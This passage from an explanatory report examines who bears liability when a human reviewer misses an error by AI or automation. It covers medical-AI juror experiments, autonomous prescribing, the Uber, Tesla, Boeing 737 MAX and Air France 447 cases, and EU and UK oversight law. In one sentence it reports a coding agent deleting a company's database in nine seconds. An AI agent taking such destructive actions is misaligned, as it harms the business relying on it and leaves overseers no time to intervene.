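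The appeals court decided only that a jury could reasonably find the software defective, and sent the case back for trial in an opinion that isn't binding on later cases. Its reasoning is still useful to anyone harmed by an AI agent whose approval screen bundles many actions under one button. The court also held that Booth was a user whom Cerner may have had a duty to warn, so warning the hospital alone might not have been enough.

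*Sampson* and *Lowe* support different conclusions, and Mello and Guha expect developers' liability to keep varying with contracts and state law. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello suggests that tools with a person in the loop may bring more liability for hospitals and clinicians, because a lawyer can connect the error to what that person did. A poor but opaque tool may even lead to fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because it is harder to prove that the opaque tool caused the harm. Mello advises hospitals to use their bargaining power to make developers pay for errors in the output, which a large hospital chain can do but a small practice probably can't.

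### How people judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

With so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

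Each participant read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. Her doctor consulted the hospital's AI system, which recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and Ella came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose Ella received.

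| Dose given | AI's advice | American public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard (rejected) | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard (accepted) | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard (rejected) | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' highest rating as 60.07, presumably a slip for 6.07.)

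All three groups thought it more reasonable for a doctor to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was nonstandard, they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of malpractice claims need not stop doctors from following AI advice. The American results closely match those of an earlier experiment from March 2020, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, so the public's view seems to have been fairly stable.

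A doctor who rejected standard advice had departed from normal practice as well as from the AI, so disagreement with the AI can't explain the whole gap. The American averages can be used to roughly separate the two effects. For the same dose, the rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whether the dose was standard or not. The standard dose was rated 0.29 points higher than the nonstandard one, whether or not the AI agreed with the doctor's choice. For these participants, then, agreeing with the AI raised the rating slightly more than following normal practice did.

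The AI's agreement raised the German doctors' rating of a nonstandard dose from 5.31 to 6.07, about the same as their rating of standard care. This could be reasonable, since a good system might find that a particular patient needs an unusual dose. It could also mean medical experts will excuse a colleague's odd decision because software suggested it.

Every average rating was above the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant leaned towards calling the doctor's decision reasonable, even though the patient was harmed. But all the participants judged one short cancer story, and they gave ratings rather than verdicts. The story also contained no sign that the AI had made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't test how people judge a doctor who had a clear chance to catch one.

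In a 2025 NEJM AI study by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, members of the public acted as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of the case. One had no AI. In the others, an AI system either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system was wrong.

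The detailed figures appear in a post by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. In every version of each case, the radiologist missed the abnormality. Of the participants who read that the AI had found the brain bleed, 72.9% sided against the radiologist, compared with 50.0% of those who read that the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

Counting the AI's flag against a radiologist who dismissed it isn't unfair in itself, but only some dismissed flags reach a court. In Berz's mammogram example, a doctor who dismissed all 98 flags would be right 89 times, and nobody would sue over those 89. A jury would see only the case of one of the nine women with cancer, so the AI would seem to have been right all along.

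Jurors were less likely to side against the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates. In the brain-bleed case, the share who did so fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned that half of the system's positive findings were false alarms. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, learning how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share from a half to a third, perhaps because a bleed that a good system overlooked seems harder to see. A developer that keeps its error rates secret may therefore make doctors who use its system look more careless than they were.

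*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (Nature Health, March 2026) describes the group's next experiment, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. The radiologist either read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or read it first without AI and then again with it. About 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

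Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that radiology practices face a trade-off, since reading a scan twice takes longer but reduces liability when the radiologist misses something. Reading twice may also help patients, because a radiologist who forms an opinion first has a better chance of finding what the AI misses, but the experiment didn't measure that. In the version where the radiologist was judged less harshly, the radiologist had missed the bleed twice, and the patient was no better off. A hospital could adopt double reading because it looks careful, without finding out whether it catches more errors.

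These experiments suggest that a doctor who wants to avoid blame should usually go along with the AI. This is a problem for the defence that the human should have caught the error, because companies rely on doctors to overrule the system when it is wrong, but jurors seem inclined to punish a doctor who wrongly overrules it. If doctors respond by deferring more often, they will catch fewer of the AI's errors.

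### The case against mandatory review

Most of the critics so far want to give doctors better conditions or less liability, but the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two co-authors would remove the doctor from some decisions. In their JAMA opinion piece of August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they write that AI already rivals or beats doctors at five tasks: eliciting medical information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to do these tasks better than a doctor using AI, and argue that a human who steps in to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

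Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right. A doctor reviews them all and overrules 60. In 20 of these cases the AI was wrong and the doctor corrects it, but in the other 40 the AI was right and the doctor replaces good advice with bad. The doctor has caught 20 of the AI's 50 errors, or 40%, but the review has raised the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 70. Somebody could still sue over one of the 30 errors the doctor missed and truthfully say that the doctor should have caught it.

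There is good evidence that doctors with access to AI can do no better than the AI alone. Physicians Practice (2026) cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did not outperform AI alone. Replying to critics in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler also cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI system questioned each patient online and recommended treatment. The doctors had access to its recommendations, but their own were worse. However, the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations, and better recommendations don't always lead to healthier patients.

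The Swedish mammography trial can't settle whether AI does better alone than with a doctor, because it had no group screened by AI alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat doctors who use it on complex reasoning tasks, but warns that such tests, like licensing exams, cover only part of what doctors do.

Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on AI in medicine the JAMA piece criticises, agrees that AI often does better when somebody has already assembled the facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in its way. He doubts that patients want only diagnosis and treatment from a doctor. The "doormen" in his title refer to the familiar point that when a hotel replaces its doorman with an automatic door, it also loses someone who greets guests and notices trouble. Wachter also cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much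 less accurately when laypeople described the cases to it than when it received written clinical summaries.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were passing on somebody else's symptoms. One of them described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", which the patient would not have done. They also cite an experiment with patient actors in which specialists judged Google's medical AI better than doctors at drawing out patients' complaints: 97% of the AI's ratings were favourable, compared with 50% of the doctors'. Keeping doormen on doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. That is a good reason to want something better, but it doesn't show how many of those cases AI would get right.

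The American Medical Association was less receptive. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people wouldn't, which is a reason to let patients choose a doctor, but their preference doesn't show that a doctor's approval makes a routine AI decision safer.

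Vinod Khosla's firm invests in technology, and his co-author Neal Khosla runs a health-technology company, so both could gain from autonomous medical AI. Doctors and their association have an obvious opposing interest. A better test than either side's interests is what the doctor adds to a particular task. A doctor who knows that a patient can't use insulin adds information, while one who looks at the same scan as a more accurate system, with no other information, may mostly add mistakes. A rule that a doctor must approve everything treats these two cases alike.

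### Systems that act without a doctor

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy for each task: giving information, giving advice, carrying out an action that a human has confirmed, acting within set limits, and managing care adaptively. The important boundary lies between the third and fourth levels, where the system stops needing a person's informed approval in each case. If no doctor reviews a decision, a developer can't blame one for missing the error. A hospital might let the same system renew an order by itself but require approval to start a new drug.

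Some medical AI systems already make decisions without a clinician's review. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient, without a clinician interpreting the image. Its developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted responsibility for the system's performance and took out malpractice insurance. Since 2019 the American Medical Association has held that developers of autonomous medical AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and must accept that liability.

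In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the system could renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. Politico reported that Doctronic had obtained a malpractice policy covering the AI.

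The insurance gives an injured patient a better chance of being paid, but it doesn't settle what the patient would have to prove. Lawton and colleagues ask whether a court should compare such a system with a reasonable doctor or with a reasonable AI system. A developer who objected that the doctor's standard was too demanding would be admitting that its product is worse than the doctor it replaces. If AI becomes clearly better than doctors, the developer might prefer the doctor's standard, and a patient might argue that matching a doctor wasn't good enough.

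In Southwick's interview, *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel acknowledges that the rules are not ready for wide use of autonomous AI. Malpractice responsibility is one obstacle, along with regulatory clearance and payment. The learned intermediary rule would also be of little use to the developer, since no doctor would receive the warning and pass it on.

When an AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor, the company could still blame other people for an error. In Utah, a pharmacist still dispenses the renewed drug and has a professional duty to check for dangerous doses and combinations. The doctor who first prescribed it may have seen the patient a year earlier, and the patient answers the system's questions about side effects. If Doctronic's system renewed a drug that had become dangerous, Doctronic's lawyers could argue that any of these people should have noticed. The pharmacist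 would be the most plausible target, though a pharmacist who sees only a valid prescription is unlikely to know that the patient's kidneys are failing.

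## Drivers and pilots who supervise automation

Drivers and pilots who supervise automation can't postpone a decision and may have only a few seconds to make it, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI system's result can usually order another test or ask a colleague. Transport accidents also leave better records than most AI errors, so investigators can often establish what the machine detected, when it acted and what the human was doing.

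### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

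The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something else, and each time the label changed it discarded her earlier positions. It also couldn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never correctly predicted her path.

The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second at that point, in case the alarm was false and to let the driver take over. After that second, the software still didn't brake hard, because Uber had programmed it not to when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

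Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. It concluded that such a driver could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

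The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. After the crash, it brought back the second person, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on and installed a system that alerts a driver who looks away for several seconds.

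Htin presents the streaming as an example of how attention declines during passive monitoring, and the NTSB similarly calls such distraction a typical effect of automation. This explains only part of Vasquez's behaviour, because she was streaming from the start that night, not just after a long, dull stretch of road. Earlier uneventful trips may have taught her that looking away was safe, but Uber could have discovered the habit by watching its own videos.

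Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

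Vasquez's job was to watch the road, she probably had time to act, and a reasonable safety driver would not have been streaming a show. She is more like Ana, the caseworker who didn't open a complete file, than Ben, who had nothing to check. But her guilt doesn't excuse Uber, which built a car that relied on its driver in an emergency and did little to check whether its drivers were paying attention.

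### The dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee pressed the accelerator, raising the car's speed from 45 mph, Autopilot's limit on that road, to 62 mph, while Autopilot continued to steer. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

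The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts both sides agreed on before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not warn McGee or apply its emergency brakes. McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. A car at 62 mph takes about 11 seconds to cover that distance, several times as long as Vasquez had.

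The case against Tesla therefore concerned what it had done earlier. Its manual told drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere, including on the road McGee was using. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car into park and then back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

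McGee testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road, but also that he expected the car to avoid a crash. According to Stempel (2025), Judge Beth Bloom reasoned in her order that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly given what he expected from Autopilot.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, and under Florida law Tesla owed only its share of that. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* puts the share at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the victims separately.

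Before the trial, Tesla told Fortune (2025) that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that Autopilot had nothing to do with it. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) called the accident "entirely the doing of a driver who was reckless in the extreme". It argued that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups made a similar argument in their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The victims' lawyers had said the car should have had three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. According to the brief, none of these was standard in 2019, and the braking feature might have made cars stop for hazards that weren't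 there.

That is a good argument about braking and a weaker one about the other two features. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac whose hands-free system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Tesla has a better point about causation. One of the victims' own experts conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot. The jury had to decide, without any way to be certain, whether he would have been as careless if he hadn't expected the car to help him.

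In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the victims' losses. The limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

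Other cases have produced no such ruling. California juries sided with Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023. In 2026, the company settled a suit over a fatal 2023 crash involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving system (Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026)) and another over an Autopilot death (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026)).

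Blaming the driver is much more convincing when the driver took over completely. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Model 3 that crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. McGee had pressed his accelerator no more than 20% of the way, and Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged.

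### Boeing's assumption about pilots

The aircraft in the next two cases did not use AI, but their pilots also had to correct an automated system that had failed. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

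Boeing had told regulators that pilots would handle this kind of malfunction with an existing procedure. The Transportation Committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

Real cockpits were also much more confusing than the ones in Boeing's tests. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated MCAS pushing the nose down without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. On the Lion Air flight, the same failure made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about speed and altitude. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they had to work out which warnings were false while MCAS pushed the nose down.

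Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for Boeing's neglect of safety work on MCAS. Boeing argued to regulators that the system had already performed well in a military tanker, although the MAX version worked differently and pilots didn't know about the differences. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

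In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed the company's procedures. He had some basis for this, since another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. The NTSB later complained that Ethiopia's investigators had paid too little attention to the Ethiopian crew's performance. But the Lion Air crew that landed safely had a third, off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the motor, but then couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying.

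A safety case that depends on pilots responding within four seconds has to work for ordinary crews on a bad day, and Boeing had evidence that even a test pilot might be too slow. In November 2021 the company accepted sole liability for compensating the families of those killed in the Ethiopian crash, and so gave up the argument that the pilots were to blame.

The criminal cases were less conclusive. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the regulator. Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, one of Boeing's former chief technical pilots, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. The government later accused Boeing of breaking the 2021 agreement, then reached a new one with the company, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. Boeing fixed the aircraft by making MCAS compare two sensors and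 limiting how far it could push the nose down, rather than by asking pilots to react faster.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up. Within about a minute the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic a little over three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

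The co-pilots could have prevented this just by holding the aircraft level until the ice cleared and the speed readings returned. France's accident investigators found that the crew never recognised the stall, although a warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. They also found that the pilots had no training in handling this failure by hand at cruising altitude. The warning was misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

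Elish uses the accident as another example of a moral crumple zone. Many accounts concentrated on the co-pilots' mistakes. She accepts that they made mistakes, but objects that the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control when doing so was unusually difficult. Designers and airlines had arranged the work this way, but people still judged the pilots as if they had been in full control.

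Her reading fits the co-pilots better than it would fit Vasquez, who chose to look at her phone. The co-pilots were trying to do their jobs and had minutes to act, but they had little chance of understanding what was happening. Still, one of them pulled the nose up and kept it up for much of the fall, which few trained pilots would defend. Better training and a better warning would have made that mistake less likely, but the pilot was still responsible for it.

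French prosecutors charged the airline and Airbus with involuntary manslaughter. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both. It found that they had been careless in how they handled the known problem of icing tubes and informed pilots about it, but that there was no certain causal link between their carelessness and the crash. At the appeal trial, which ran from September to November 2025, prosecutors asked the court to convict both companies, and the court set its judgment for 21 May 2026.

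### How people divide blame between driver and car

The public also tends to focus on the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine sharing control both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

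That second situation is the usual one when a company says a human should have caught the error. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will put too little blame on faulty cars for this reason, and suggest that national safety rules may work better. The Florida jury's division of fault between McGee and Tesla is consistent with their results, but the evidence against McGee was strong enough to explain it without bias.

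*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people make allowances for how hard it is to take over. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but they still blamed the driver most. This is more worrying than if they had not recognised it, because explaining to a jury how attention declines may not change its verdict.

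Peng Liu and Yong Du, in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation* (2022), found that participants judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it than when a human had. But people seem more forgiving of the software when there is also a careless human to consider, so a company may gain more by blaming a supervising driver than by defending its software. All these participants were judging short written stories, though, and a real jury hears weeks of evidence about what the company knew.

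### When the person in the driving seat is immune

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle responsibility before a crash happens. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is not criminally liable for how the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. They are still responsible for things like insurance and seat belts, and they must stay fit to drive.

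The immunity ends when the person takes control, or when the time allowed for responding to a "transition demand", the car's request to take over, runs out. From then on, the law treats them as an ordinary driver. To qualify for authorisation, a car must make the demand easy to notice, give the person enough time to prepare, and deal safely with someone who doesn't respond.

The Act does not specify a number of seconds. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires a car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over before it starts to stop itself, except in an emergency. That is longer than the 737 MAX's pilots were supposed to need, and it should be long enough to put down a phone and take the wheel. It might not be long enough to understand an unusual situation, which the Air France pilots failed to do in several minutes. The requirement to handle a failed handover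 safely is therefore at least as important as the time limit.

While the person is immune, the company that obtained the authorisation, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine it, order it to make changes or suspend the authorisation, and hiding safety information from them is a crime. An injured person doesn't need to wait for that process, because under a 2018 law the car's insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

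This would have helped neither Vasquez nor McGee, since both were using systems that required them to watch the road. British drivers who use such systems will remain responsible, but the Act makes it an offence to market one in a way that could confuse people into thinking it drives itself. A name like "Autopilot" could break that rule. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

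A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to blame. In Britain, a licensed operator will be responsible for overseeing such journeys. A company can still blame other road users, or the staff who help its cars remotely. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The human driver fled and clearly deserved blame for the first collision, but California suspended Cruise's driverless permits over what its car did next and what the company told regulators about it.

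### What carries over to medicine and office work

The most obvious difference is how much time people have to catch an error. Vasquez had a few seconds, whereas a radiologist who suspects that an AI system has missed a cancer can usually look again. When an AI agent waits for approval, its reviewer has as much time as the employer allows. But the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, which left people about as much time to intervene as a car does.

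Anyone who relies on a human response should measure it with ordinary staff and the distractions of a real failure. A hospital that tests whether doctors notice a wrong AI result on a quiet afternoon, with nothing else on the screen, is repeating the mistake Boeing made in its simulator test. The British rules on handovers matter less for software, because an agent can often stop and wait, while a car can't safely stop in the middle of a motorway and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

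Airline pilots regularly practise handling failures in simulators, and few clinicians or office workers do anything similar with AI. Htin thinks they should, and would hold a hospital liable if it didn't use simulations to train staff for cases where a diagnostic AI hallucinates or is biased. He cites the Sriwijaya Air crash of 2021, in which the pilots didn't notice for several minutes that a faulty autothrottle was producing uneven thrust, and then couldn't recover when the autopilot disengaged.

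This kind of training is a good idea for known failures, such as a tool mistaking a type of cyst for cancer. It would be harder to provide for a general-purpose agent, which can fail in many ways and may change every few weeks. The Air France pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed, but not at the altitude where it happened to them. A deployer can't assume that reviewers trained on past errors will recognise new ones.

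Independent investigation should carry over much better. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and American law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, which makes it easier for people to tell investigators what went wrong. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body does similar work in health care, but the United States has no medical equivalent. After an AI agent causes harm, the company involved usually investigates itself. In the Kiro outage, no independent party established whether the engineer ever saw a prompt.

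Such investigations alone don't prevent unfair blame. Prosecutors charged Vasquez after the NTSB had published its criticism of Uber, and they charged nobody else at the company. Without the investigation, however, the public would still have known about her phone but much less about the automatic braking that Uber had switched off.

Reviewers in medicine and office work have less excuse for missing an error because they can take time to check, at least when they control the pace. A second radiologist can read the same mammogram the next day, and a manager can usually shorten a reviewer's queue to allow more time for each case. Drivers can't go back and watch the road again, and Uber's engineers couldn't have given Vasquez another minute to see Herzberg.

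## Rules for dividing responsibility

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed five main ways to decide who answers for an error that a supervising human missed. An organisation can name a particular human, or the law can require human review to be real. The law can also make developers liable as agents become more autonomous, put liability on whoever can best prevent the harm, or have an insurer or public fund pay the injured person without first determining who was at fault.

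An invented case helps to compare the rules. A hospital uses an AI agent to adjust patients' infusions of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots and is dosed by body weight. One patient weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms, but the agent reads his weight as 154 kilograms. It proposes raising his infusion from 1,260 units an hour to 2,772. Erin, a nurse, approves the change, and the patient suffers internal bleeding. A court would value his injuries at $800,000.

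Erin gets about 240 such requests in a 12-hour shift and has roughly two hours for them between her other duties, or 30 seconds each. The request gives the new rate and the reason, "adjusted for weight", but not the weight. She could look that up in the patient's chart, but a proper check takes two minutes, so checking every request would take eight hours. The new rate would be right for a very heavy patient, so it doesn't look impossible. The developer never tested the agent on records that mix pounds and kilograms.

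### A named human for every decision

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 experts whether governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 72% agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. The article presenting the survey's results recommended that organisations "name a human accountable for every decision", because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible.

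Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to escape responsibility. Some evidence suggests that such language also weakens review. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the AI was presented as an employee, the managers found 18% fewer errors and assigned less of the accountability for errors to individuals and more to the AI.

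Naming a responsible human risks making that person a moral crumple zone. Erin's name is already in the approval log, so the hospital could comply with the recommendation without changing anything. SmarterArticles cites a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology in which employers expected workers to defend AI decisions that the workers had not made. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* argues for working out how a failure happened and dividing ownership of it among teams, rather than looking for a single culprit.

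The September article also recommended governing "the system, not the agent", which extends responsibility to the developers, the company using the agent and the people who decided what it would do. SmarterArticles sees a tension between this and naming one human, because a name is much easier to produce than a working system of shared responsibility.

Most of that tension disappears if the named human has power over the system and "accountable" means having to explain failures and correct them. The hospital could name the executive who decides which doses the agent may change and how many requests each nurse receives. That executive can't examine every heparin dose, but can find out whether the nurses have time to. Since 2016, British banks have similarly had to make senior managers responsible for particular areas of the business, and regulators can penalise a manager who didn't take reasonable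 steps to prevent a breach in their area.

Some of the experts would not apply the rule everywhere. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents as autonomous "may be just fine" when the stakes are low. That seems right, since requiring a named human for every trivial decision would mostly add paperwork.

### Requirements that review be real

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers (roughly, developers) to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

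Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The heparin agent would probably fall into the second group, as part of a medical device.

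Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question whether requiring awareness is enough. They argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address other causes of the bias, such as the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. The requirement is also hard to enforce, because a regulator would struggle to prove that a particular approval resulted from bias. They propose that technical standards should draw on research into how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be responsible for reducing the bias.

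The heparin case supports their criticism. Erin could know all about automation bias and still have only 30 seconds for each request. Article 26 sets no maximum workload, although a regulator could reasonably argue that "necessary support" includes enough time.

Data-protection law also addresses when a decision is really a human's. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can't avoid the restriction by adding a human who approves everything. Under guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

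In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in deciding whether to sign a contract. The score can count as the decision even if someone at the lender makes the final choice.

Britain has a similar test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Britain has also relaxed its restrictions on many automated decisions but kept tighter ones for those based on sensitive data, such as health records.

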